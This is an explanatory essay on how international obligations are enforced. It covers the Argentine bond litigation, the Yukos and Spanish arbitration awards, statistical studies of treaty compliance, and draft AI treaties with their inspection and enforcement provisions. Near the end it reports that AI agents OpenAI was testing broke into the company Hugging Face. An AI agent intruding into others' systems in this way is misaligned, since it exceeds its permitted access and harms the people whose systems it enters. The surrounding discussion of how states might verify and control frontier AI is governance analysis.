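The Libertad, a sailing ship on which the Argentine navy trains its cadets, arrived in the Ghanaian port of Tema on 1 October 2012. The next day NML, which was trying to seize the ship, obtained a court order in Accra that stopped it from leaving. The fund claimed $300 million on its bonds, according to Reuters' *GERMANY*. The Ghanaian judge held that Argentina's waiver covered the ship.

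Argentina took Ghana to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Orders Release of Argentine Frigate “ARA Libertad”* (2012), the judges unanimously ordered Ghana on 15 December to release the ship at once. They noted that warships have immunity and that holding one by force could endanger friendly relations between states. NML got no money from the seizure, which embarrassed Argentina but also drew Ghana into a dispute that was not its own.

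NML had more success with an order that restricted Argentina's payments instead of seizing its property. Argentina had promised to treat the old bonds at least as well as its other foreign debt, but it was paying the holders of the new bonds while its law forbade payment on the old ones. A New York judge, Thomas Griesa, ordered it to pay both groups in the same proportion. If Argentina paid all the interest due on the new bonds, it also had to pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs everything due to them, which came to about $1.33 billion because the default had made their whole debt payable immediately.

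The order worked through the companies that handled the payments. In *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that the order also bound Bank of New York Mellon, which received Argentina's money for the new bondholders, and the clearing systems that passed it on. The court rejected Argentina's claim to immunity because the order took no property and let Argentina pay from any funds it chose. Argentina's lawyer told the court that Argentina would not voluntarily obey.

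In June 2014 the Supreme Court refused to hear Argentina's appeal. The same day, it let NML demand bank records about Argentine assets around the world. Ropes & Gray's *Implications of the Argentina Debt Litigation for Foreign Sovereign Immunity* (2014) notes that both decisions went against the US Justice Department's position. The next month Argentina defaulted again. It had sent the interest to Bank of New York Mellon, but the bank could not pass it on.

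President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner held out until she left office in December 2015. Her successor, Mauricio Macri, wanted to borrow abroad again and settled within three months. Argentina agreed to pay four of the funds $4.653 billion, about 75% of what they claimed, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). In April 2016 it sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used $9.3 billion to pay the funds that had sued, Taipei Times (2016) reported. Griesa then lifted his order, citing the change of government, according to VOA.

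The order mattered because Argentina's payments went through New York and the country needed foreign credit. But Kirchner was willing to do without that credit and did not settle. As with the sanctions on Iran, the pressure led to a deal only after an election brought in a government that wanted relief.

### The Yukos shareholders and Russia

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil producer until the authorities arrested its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and broke the company up in the mid-2000s. The state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production unit. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague found that Russia had expropriated Yukos and ordered it to pay three former shareholders about $50 billion, the largest award ever made against a state.

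The shareholders had sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Russia signed the treaty in 1994 but never ratified it, so the treaty would not normally have bound it. But signatories to this treaty agree to apply it provisionally, as far as their own law allows. Russia argued that its law did not allow it to arbitrate such a dispute.

Russia does not belong to ICSID, so it could ask the courts of the Netherlands, where the arbitration took place, to set the awards aside. A Dutch court set them aside in 2016, and an appeal court restored them in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court ended the challenge in October 2025, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа*.

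On 2 March 2026 the High Court in London ruled that the shareholders may try to enforce the awards against Russian state assets in Britain. Russia had accused Yukos's former owners of fraud, but the judge held that this was no defence. Russia appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because there was a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson (2026), in *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November a federal court in the United States put the shareholders' lawsuit there on hold (Dreid (2026), in *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

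Russia now owes the Yukos shareholders more than $65 billion, including interest. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the amount recovered at about $1.9 million, roughly $3 for every $100,000 owed. onvista's *Ex-Yukos-Aktionäre setzen Milliardenanspruch durch* (2026) describes an auction of 18 Russian vodka brands, including Stolichnaya, which brought in most or all of that money. The arbitrators had awarded the shareholders $60 million for legal costs alone.

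The Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022 would cover the debt several times over, but central bank immunity prevents private creditors from seizing them. Russia has also used its power to protect other assets. In June 2015 bailiffs acting for the shareholders froze Russian state property in Belgium and France, and Russia threatened to freeze foreign state property in Moscow. Two months later Belgium passed a law that made such seizures harder, and France did so the following year.

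### Spain's unpaid renewable-energy awards

Spain offered generous subsidies to wind and solar investors in 2007 and cut them between 2010 and 2014, even for plants already built. Investors brought 52 arbitrations under the Energy Charter Treaty. Spain has lost 27, though it is still challenging several of those awards, according to Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review spain* (2026). By December 2025 Spain owed €2,292 million, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*. The awards made up €1,755 million, and interest and legal costs had added 31% to that amount.

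Spain could afford to pay, but it argues that European law forbids payment. The EU's highest court has held that member states may not submit disputes with investors from other member states to this kind of arbitration. The European Commission says that paying such an award may also be an unlawful subsidy.

Courts outside the EU have mostly rejected this defence. The US Supreme Court turned down Spain's appeals at the end of June 2026, and within hours a federal judge confirmed another award against it (Sánchez de la Cruz, *Empieza el efecto dominó*, 2026). By October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026), and creditors could enforce about €935 million there (Economía Digital, *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto*, 2026). An Australian court has ordered Spain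 to pay more than €469 million on four awards (Chambers, *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, 2025). These sums overlap because creditors take the same award to several countries. The energy company NextEra, for example, has pursued its €291 million award in the United States, Australia and Singapore.

Inside the EU, creditors have had their best results in Belgium. Eurocontrol, an air traffic organisation based in Brussels, collects fees from airlines and passes Spain's share to Enaire, a Spanish state company. Creditors had frozen around €840 million of these payments by May 2026, according to El Periódico's *Un fondo buitre embarga 840 millones a España y presiona al Gobierno* (2026). But on 20 October a Belgian court lifted a €75.76 million freeze, ruling that it was contrary to EU law (Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España al declarar ilegal ejecución* (2026)).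 If other Belgian judges follow that ruling, creditors will lose their best source of leverage.

Creditors have looked for other assets, and by August they had listed 400 that they thought they could seize (Morcillo, 2026, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*). A court in The Hague let one of them seize the Dutch headquarters of the Cervantes Institute, Spain's cultural organisation (Hanson, 2026, *Hague Court Lets ICSID Creditor Seize Spain-Owned Building*). Some investigated the Spanish football federation's commercial partners before the 2026 World Cup (The Corner, *Renewables arbitration awards threaten Spain at World Cup*).

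Spain has paid only once, in June 2025, when it gave €32 million to Blasket, an American fund that had bought the rights to an award won by the Japanese company JGC. The money came from a deposit that Spain had made in Belgium after an earlier seizure. The payment suggests that a seizure can get a state to settle, but it covered little more than 1% of what Spain owes. OKDIARIO's *El abogado general del Tribunal de Justicia Europeo tumba la tesis* reports that the European Commission opened an investigation in August 2026 into whether the payment was lawful. The article, which relies partly on the creditors, also reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has since concluded that compensation of this kind is not automatically a subsidy. The judges do not have to follow him, but if they do, Spain will lose one of its main reasons for not paying.

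### What private claimants can achieve

Private claimants keep going when governments would rather drop the matter, because they want only to be paid, while a foreign ministry has many interests to balance. NML won in New York even though the US government argued against it, and the Yukos shareholders have kept pressing their claims through several attempts to improve relations with Russia.

Diplomats therefore cannot easily trade such a claim away, though governments can still obstruct it, as Belgium and France did when they changed their seizure laws. The United States went further in 1981. As part of the deal that freed its embassy hostages, it ended private lawsuits against Iran in American courts and sent the claims to a special tribunal.

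An award can cost a state money without changing what the state does. ICSID members have to enforce only the part of an award that orders payment. Spain did not have to restore its subsidies, and Rosneft kept the oilfields. That limit matters little when the breach was a failure to pay, as in Argentina, but money would be a poor substitute for compliance with a treaty that limits weapons or pollution.

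The prospect of paying damages could still deter a breach. In the compliance condition set out earlier, an award counts towards L, the violator's loss, but is discounted for the chance that it won't be collected. Russia loses hardly anything from a $65 billion award that nobody can collect. Spain has more to lose, because its companies and public bodies do business in countries whose courts will help its creditors.

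Few victims of a broken treaty have a claim that is worth pursuing. If pursuing a state costs €10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, a fund needs a claim of €40 million to break even, even if it gets the claim for free. Blasket can pursue smaller awards because it has bought several against Spain and can use one search for assets to collect on all of them. Buying awards is now a less certain business in England, where the Court of Appeal ruled in November 2026 that the winners of a €29.3 million award could not transfer it (Dourou (2026), in *Spain Blocks Investors' €29M ICSID Award Assignment*). People whose health suffers because a state breaks an environmental treaty seldom have a claim they could sell.

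### Whether investor claims deter good laws

Critics object that governments will avoid useful laws if foreign companies can demand compensation for them. In 2011 the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Australia over a law requiring plain cigarette packets. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in December 2015 because Philip Morris had rearranged its ownership to gain the treaty's protection when it could already foresee the dispute. But the claim had helped to delay a similar health law in New Zealand by about three years. The government there waited until the case was over and passed the law in 2016.

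Defenders reply that states chose to make these promises. In NextEra's case, Singapore's Court of Appeal saw nothing unfair in making Spain bear the consequences of obligations it had freely accepted, according to Libertad Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla del caso NextEra por los impagos* (2026). An award also leaves the law in place, so Spain could cut its subsidies but had to compensate investors who had relied on them to build plants. And arbitrators often side with the state. Philip Morris also lost a case against Uruguay and had to pay $7 million towards that country's costs.

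The Spanish government says that investors misuse arbitration to attack legitimate policy changes and that its own courts protect them well enough. But *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025) points out that those courts dismissed almost all the investors' claims over the subsidy cuts. This could mean that the cuts were lawful in Spain, or that investors needed a judge from outside the country.

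The reply works well for a specific promise that persuaded someone to invest. It is weaker where the treaty promises only "fair and equitable treatment", because a government cannot predict how arbitrators will interpret those words. A rich state can take that risk, but a poor one may drop a sound law because it cannot afford the legal costs even if it wins. Nobody can say how often this happens, since there is little record of laws that governments never propose.

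### States that leave

Many governments have decided that the risk is too high. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left ICSID between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador rejoined in 2021. Honduras left in 2024. India has ended dozens of investment treaties since 2016. France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, mainly because it protected investments in fossil fuels. Spain, the United Kingdom and the EU followed in 2025.

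The United States has also retreated from investor arbitration, although no arbitrators ever ordered it to pay an investor under NAFTA, its former trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended such arbitration between the United States and Canada and restricted it between the United States and Mexico.

Leaving the Energy Charter Treaty gives a state less protection than Canada got by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Silván and Manzanedo note that Spain's exit affects neither pending cases nor existing awards. The treaty also protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, but a British oil company sued it the next year over a ban on drilling near the coast and won about €190 million in 2022. An ICSID committee annulled that award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

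## What studies of many treaties show

The disputes over American steel tariffs, Iran's centrifuges and Spain's unpaid awards are well documented because they caused trouble. Thousands of other treaties never make the news, whether governments keep them or ignore them. A few famous disputes can therefore show that pressure sometimes moves a powerful state, but not how often. Each outcome also has several possible explanations, and nobody can observe what President Bush would have done about the steel tariffs without the European retaliation list.

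Researchers try to get around this by comparing many states or treaties at once. Their results support enforcement, with some large reservations, but the evidence is weakest for great powers and weapons.

### Comparing states that join with states that don't

Suppose that 100 states have the chance to sign a treaty against restricting foreign payments, and half of them sign. The figures are invented.

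| | Restricted payments before | Restricted payments five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 50 states that signed | 12 (24%) | 10 (20%) |
| 50 states that did not sign | 32 (64%) | 30 (60%) |

The treaty attracted states that already behaved well, but it had no effect on restrictions. Signatories were 40 percentage points ahead of non-signatories before they signed, and both groups then improved by the same 4 points. A researcher who looks only at the last column will wrongly conclude that the treaty cut restrictions by 40 points.

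One way to deal with the selection problem is to compare the change in each group, as this table does. This fails if the signatories were about to change anyway, for example because they had just elected reformers. Another method, matching, pairs each signatory with a non-signatory of similar wealth, trade and politics. Matching accounts only for differences that someone has measured, and nobody has a good measure of how much a finance minister wants to keep a promise. A third method uses a statistical model to estimate the influence of such hidden factors, but the result depends on the model's assumptions.

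Researchers can't avoid these problems by assigning treaties to states at random, because no government would take part. And when nearly every state has joined a treaty, hardly any non-members are left for comparison. This is true of the Montreal Protocol and of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified.

### The dispute over currency restrictions

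One of the best tests concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states that run short of foreign currency. A state that joins the IMF may keep its existing restrictions on payments for imports and other current transactions, with no fixed end date. If it later accepts Article VIII of the fund's agreement, it promises to end any restrictions the fund hasn't approved. States accepted the article at different times, so researchers can compare members that had made the promise with those that hadn't. The IMF seldom punishes a breach, so this comparison tests the effect of the legal promise more than that of formal penalties.

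Simmons (2000) found in *International Law and State Behavior* that states that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for economic conditions. She attributed this mainly to reputation, because a government that makes this promise hopes to attract investors, and breaking it would alarm them. States also complied more when others in their region did.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the question and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they accepted the article, so acceptance may have certified states that had already reformed. She jointly estimated which states accept the article and which restrict payments. If states that accept unexpectedly, given their circumstances, also comply better than expected, some hidden factor probably explains both.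 Once she allowed for such factors, acceptance itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. This is logically sound, since a gym may attract people who are already fit and still make them fitter. They also criticised von Stein's estimator because it depends on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed and need not approach the true answer even with unlimited data. They calculated that selection accounts for little of the gap between the two sets of results. When they matched similar states before comparing them, they again found that the promise had a substantial and lasting effect.

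Matching can't rule out the hidden factors that worried von Stein, so the reply did not end the argument. In 2009 Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren partly addressed this problem by studying states where the government had moved to the left after the state accepted Article VIII. These new governments had inherited the commitment rather than chosen it, and probably liked it less than the governments that made it. The study found that the commitment still reduced restrictions. On balance, Article VIII probably constrained states somewhat, though less than a simple comparison of members and non-members suggests.

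Almost none of the evidence for this result comes from great powers. The United States accepted the article in 1946, and China and Russia did so only in 1996, so none of the three changed groups for most of the period. The article also required something that many finance ministries came to want anyway.

### Fifty-three treaties pooled

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) studied the question on a much larger scale in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, using the methods medical researchers use to combine many trials of one drug. From about 24,000 records, they found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect, and pooled the 82 that were of higher quality and reported enough detail. These gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian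 problems, the sea and security, the pooled results showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour. To put the results on a common scale, the team converted them to Z-statistics, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 2% with a standard error of 0.5, and another cuts it by 20% with a standard error of 10. The first scores 4 and the second only 2, although the second may cut pollution by ten times as much. The pooled figures therefore show how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but little about how large it is.

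A missing effect is also hard to interpret because, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, many treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies. The Convention on the Rights of the Child performed worst and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. But the measurements may be at fault too. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that human rights monitors now look harder and apply stricter standards than before, so a state's rating can fall while its conduct improves. When he corrected for this, states that ratified human rights treaties appeared to have better practices than states that did not.

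The good result for trade also calls for some caution. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that joining GATT or the WTO made states trade more, and economists have since argued about whether his methods explain this result. But the pooled studies covered more than trade, and two of the largest benefits they found for GATT were less child labour and easier migration to new members.

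Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that evaluated a treaty at its signing than in those that evaluated it after ratification or entry into force. They infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and persuasion that surround negotiations, and less through legal obligation. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing course, in which case a study would find a large "effect" around the signing even if the treaty did nothing. The finding that treaties negotiated in small groups do better has a similar alternative explanation, since small groups are often made up of states that already agree.

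### Whether enforcement made the difference

The team compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This weakens the case for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. Transparency may still be useful, though, because someone has to detect a breach before it can be sanctioned.

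The definition of enforcement matters. Hoffman and colleagues define it as sanctioning noncompliance. Mathieu Poirier and Hoffman, two of the co-authors, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier described enforcement as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority delivers. An earlier plan for the research, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement more broadly to include "naming and shaming" and measures that states use outside the treaty text.

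As Poirier describes it, the result covers little of what wronged states do on their own. A government takes a countermeasure, such as the American order against Air France, on its own authority. The study therefore supports writing agreed sanctions into a treaty, but it does not show whether a treaty that relies on self-help would work as well.

Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. One likely reason is that members of a trade treaty can answer a breach by closing their own markets, even if the treaty has no clause about sanctions. Members of a human rights treaty cannot respond in kind, because mistreating their own citizens would not punish the violator. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, self-help can support a treaty when each side can withhold a benefit that the other wants.

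*Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*, published in World Commerce Review, compares states that signed trade agreements containing promises on labour rights or the environment with states that signed similar agreements without them. It uses a newer method, synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds the comparison group from states whose earlier trends resembled those of the signatories. Among unenforceable promises, the only significant environmental improvement was a fall in fine-particle pollution, of about 5% of the average level, under agreements with the EU. Some outcomes got worse under agreements without the EU.

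So including a promise in a trade agreement doesn't seem to strengthen it much unless someone can withdraw the trade benefits. Emilie Hafner-Burton, a political scientist, reported in 2005 that agreements which made trade benefits conditional on human rights reduced repression, while softer agreements did not. Her study fits the idea that enforcement matters, but governments that accept such conditions may already intend to behave better, which is the selection problem again.

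### Deeper treaties have stronger enforcement

Negotiators apparently expect enforcement to matter. Downs and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five mentioned a response too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten specified sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines, or enforcement through domestic law.

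The team then scored each agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 means they rise together in a perfect line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Differences in one score therefore account statistically for about 55% of the variation in the other. The correlation is very high for political science, and it supports the tariff model that Downs and his co-authors had published two years earlier.

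The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since the signing, whereas Downs usually defines it as what a treaty demands of its members. If emissions fell because cleaner fuel became cheaper, the treaty would get credit for it. A high correlation could also arise either because negotiators attach stronger enforcement to more demanding treaties or because stronger enforcement produces more change, and the measure can't separate the two. Downs himself calls the depth scores crude and advises "a healthy dose of skepticism".

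He also explains why a cleaner test is difficult. It would require many demanding treaties that differed only in whether they had enforcement. If negotiators nearly always attach enforcement to demanding treaties, there are very few without it to compare. He mentions a few exceptions, including ambitious but weakly enforced agreements under eleven fisheries commissions, and says that such exceptions often had trouble with compliance.

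Only one in five of the agreements Downs studied specified a sanction. Hoffman and colleagues analyzed 53 treaties, including trade treaties. If sanctions are similarly rare in other fields, their finding about enforcement probably rests on a small number of those treaties. That is a good reason to follow their wording and say only that enforcement has the potential to improve results.

Enforcement could still do harm if it deterred states from joining. To check this, Downs compared two groups from the same fifty agreements. Fourteen had started with wide membership, soft obligations, near-unanimous voting and no coercion, in the hope that members would come to want more. Seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The typical agreement in the second group achieved significantly more, even after allowing for its size, while nearly a third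 of the first group seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the stricter agreements grew by 308% on average, roughly the growth from four members to sixteen. With only seven agreements, one or two that grew quickly could account for much of that average, but the comparison is still evidence against the fear that strict agreements stay small.

### When the United States wants enforcement

Negotiators usually work by consensus, so a treaty gets strong enforcement only if the most powerful states in the negotiations accept it. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, argue that US support for enforcement depends on whose conduct it would change.

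| | Others would change a lot | Others would change little |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States would change a lot** | Depends on the balance of gains and costs | Strong opposition |
| **The United States would change little** | Strong support | Indifference |

They applied this to five treaties and interviewed 14 officials, observers and experts, most of them in Washington. The Montreal Protocol belongs in the lower left of the table. The United States had already restricted CFCs at home, and the trade limits on non-parties were largely its own proposal. When the WTO was created, American officials expected enforcement to bind the United States too, but they thought it would win more cases than it lost.

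The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. Its members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend sanctions, and take grave cases to the Security Council. The United States could lose its vote in the treaty organisation, but it can veto any mandatory sanctions against itself. Hovi and Skodvin count this protection as a reason for American support. By contrast, the International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes without the Security Council's approval, and the United States has stayed out. Because American forces operate all over the world, the United States had more to fear from prosecutions than most members did. One interviewee thought the United States would probably have joined if the Council had been in control.

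In May 2017 Hovi and Skodvin wrote that growing protectionism might turn the United States against WTO enforcement. That year the United States began refusing to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body, which gives their argument some support. The argument also fits Russia's and China's acceptance of snapback, which could change Iran's conduct a great deal but their own very little.

The five treaties are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Hovi and Skodvin chose them as important examples of treaties with enforcement, so their sample excludes the many negotiations that never produced such a treaty. They also define support as what a president's negotiators said they would accept. The United States pushed for strict enforcement of the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so it was never bound by the enforcement it had supported.

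Hovi and Skodvin also argue that the United States can safely back enforcement because it tends to comply with what it ratifies, partly because campaigners can sue if it doesn't. But American courts refused to stop aid to the contras, which suggests that this protection is patchy. Nearly all the interviewees raised another motive, protecting American sovereignty, which some said could outweigh any practical gain. The United States follows most of the rules in the Law of the Sea Convention but still has not joined it, which supports their view to some extent. Several interviewees linked this concern to open-ended obligations, whose meaning a foreign tribunal might later extend. A precise treaty would reduce that worry, but it would not satisfy a senator who objects to any outside judge.

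### Great powers and security treaties

Most studies that cover many states count each one equally, so in a study of 150 states the United States has no more weight than Uruguay. The result describes the average state, and that average could suggest that a treaty works if it held 140 small states to their promises while the most powerful ones did as they liked. Researchers can't solve this by studying only great powers, because there are too few of them.

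Suppose a great power without a treaty has a 2% chance each year of starting a certain weapons programme, and a treaty halves that risk. Over fifty years, five great powers would start about five programmes without the treaty and two or three with it. But if the treaty did nothing, we would still see two or fewer about one time in eight, by luck. Even with perfect records for all fifty years, we could not reliably distinguish a treaty that halved the risk from one that had no effect.

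The pooled finding that security treaties had no measurable effect also leaves out the main agreements by which two great powers limited their own weapons. According to Poirier and Hoffman, Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT, START, the INF treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in its original form.

Research on single security treaties is a little more encouraging. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that states that ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for each state's general willingness to make commitments. They estimated that willingness from the state's record with other treaties, which captures some of the hidden differences between states that simpler comparisons miss. But the treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons,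 so the finding is evidence only about other states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds great powers and small states to the same ban, and its record is mixed. The United States and Russia both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their stocks, and the other members let them finish late under closer reporting. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria, which had used chemical weapons after joining, lost its voting rights in 2021. Britain accused Russia of using an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. More than twenty states expelled Russian diplomats, which was retorsion and needed no vote, but Russia kept its rights under the treaty.

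## Draft AI agreements that leave enforcement to the parties

Inspectors check the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and those members can suspend a state that breaks it. But as of early December 2026, no treaty limited how powerful an AI system a state may build. The most detailed draft of such a treaty would leave the United States and China to enforce it against each other.

### What governments have agreed so far

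The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began to sign in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention obliges parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives them more choice over how to deal with private companies. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each party reports its own progress to a conference of the parties, and disputes go to negotiation or another peaceful procedure that both sides accept. The convention provides for no sanctions. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China took no part in the negotiations.

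The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass humans. China also announced both, but used the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

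*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that the United States and China have not said what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Until they do, the channel creates no duty definite enough to breach. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network and China did not report it, the United States might have other grounds for complaint, but it could not lawfully take countermeasures over the failure to report.

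Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

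An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral statement about Greenland that its foreign minister had made to a Danish diplomat. But the state must have intended to bind itself, and an American minister's summary on television is weak evidence that China intended this.

Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September. They asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Tribune reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

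Chatham House, a British research institute, explains why both countries might refuse. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits on companies it can regulate itself, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its models and how its companies train them. The institute thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. There has already been a serious incident, which the leaders who signed the call cited. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, the United States and China had agreed on a way to warn each other, but not on any limit.

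### A treaty written out in full

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a complete draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They concede that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement and that many of its numbers are guesses. But because they wrote out the articles, we can trace how the agreement would handle a breach.

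The draft is very deep, meaning that it would require large changes in what states do. Parties would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about three times that many. Parties would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and would keep all AI chips, except small groups of them, at declared sites where inspectors could see how they were used. States outside the agreement would have no right to such chips, much as the Montreal Protocol cut non-parties off from trade in CFCs. The restrictions could last for decades.

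An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, though others might join later. The council would make its main decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's actions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two states, and that a small council can respond faster to changes in the technology. Other parties could complain to the council and suggest amendments, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent.

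### Following a suspected breach

Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared data centre in western China that draws as much power as a large training run. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. China says the site runs weather forecasts. The table shows the steps the United States can take if it does not believe this.

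| Step | What the draft provides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | The council approves it, and inspectors get access within 24 hours | China withholds its consent |
| Finding of a breach | The council decides | China withholds its consent |
| Order to give up chips, or a call for sanctions | The council acts on its finding | There is no finding |
| Protective Action | Any party may act on "credible evidence" | Only China's ability to resist or strike back |
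| Review of that action | The council decides whether it was justified | The United States withholds its consent |

The draft doesn't require a council member to recuse itself when its own conduct is in question. If the United States suspected a Chinese laboratory, China could therefore block every step before the use of force, and the United States could then block any finding that it had used force without good reason. If China suspected an American laboratory, the roles would reverse. The short deadlines don't solve this, because they apply to the accused state's first answers and the council has no deadline.

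Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has almost the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The WTO adopted a similar rule when it let rulings take effect unless every member objected, and the snapback procedure for Iran also worked in a similar way. A council of two can't copy the chemical weapons rule exactly, because if the accuser and the accused both stood aside, nobody would be left to vote. It could instead give each member the right to inspect the other a fixed number of times a year. A member might still hesitate to use that right. By 2022, 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no party had asked for a challenge inspection.

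The weakness mainly affects undeclared sites, since inspectors would already be at declared ones. It also disappears if the suspected state is not on the council, so the procedure would work best against the states least able to build superintelligence. For example, the United States and China could agree within days to inspect a site in Brazil and call for sanctions if Brazil refused.

### Whether a treaty can permit force

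If a council member breaches the agreement, the only remedy left is Article XII. It lets any party take Protective Actions against any state that is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, whether or not that state has joined. Except in an emergency, a party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, or seize or bomb its chips. The party must publish its reasons, use no more force than necessary and stop once the threat has ended. It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

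The milder measures would mostly be lawful even without Article XII. A visa ban is usually retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and a state could defend an asset freeze as a countermeasure if the breach was real. Force is harder to justify. Countermeasures may not involve it, and the UN Charter permits it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over any conflicting treaty. Most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void.

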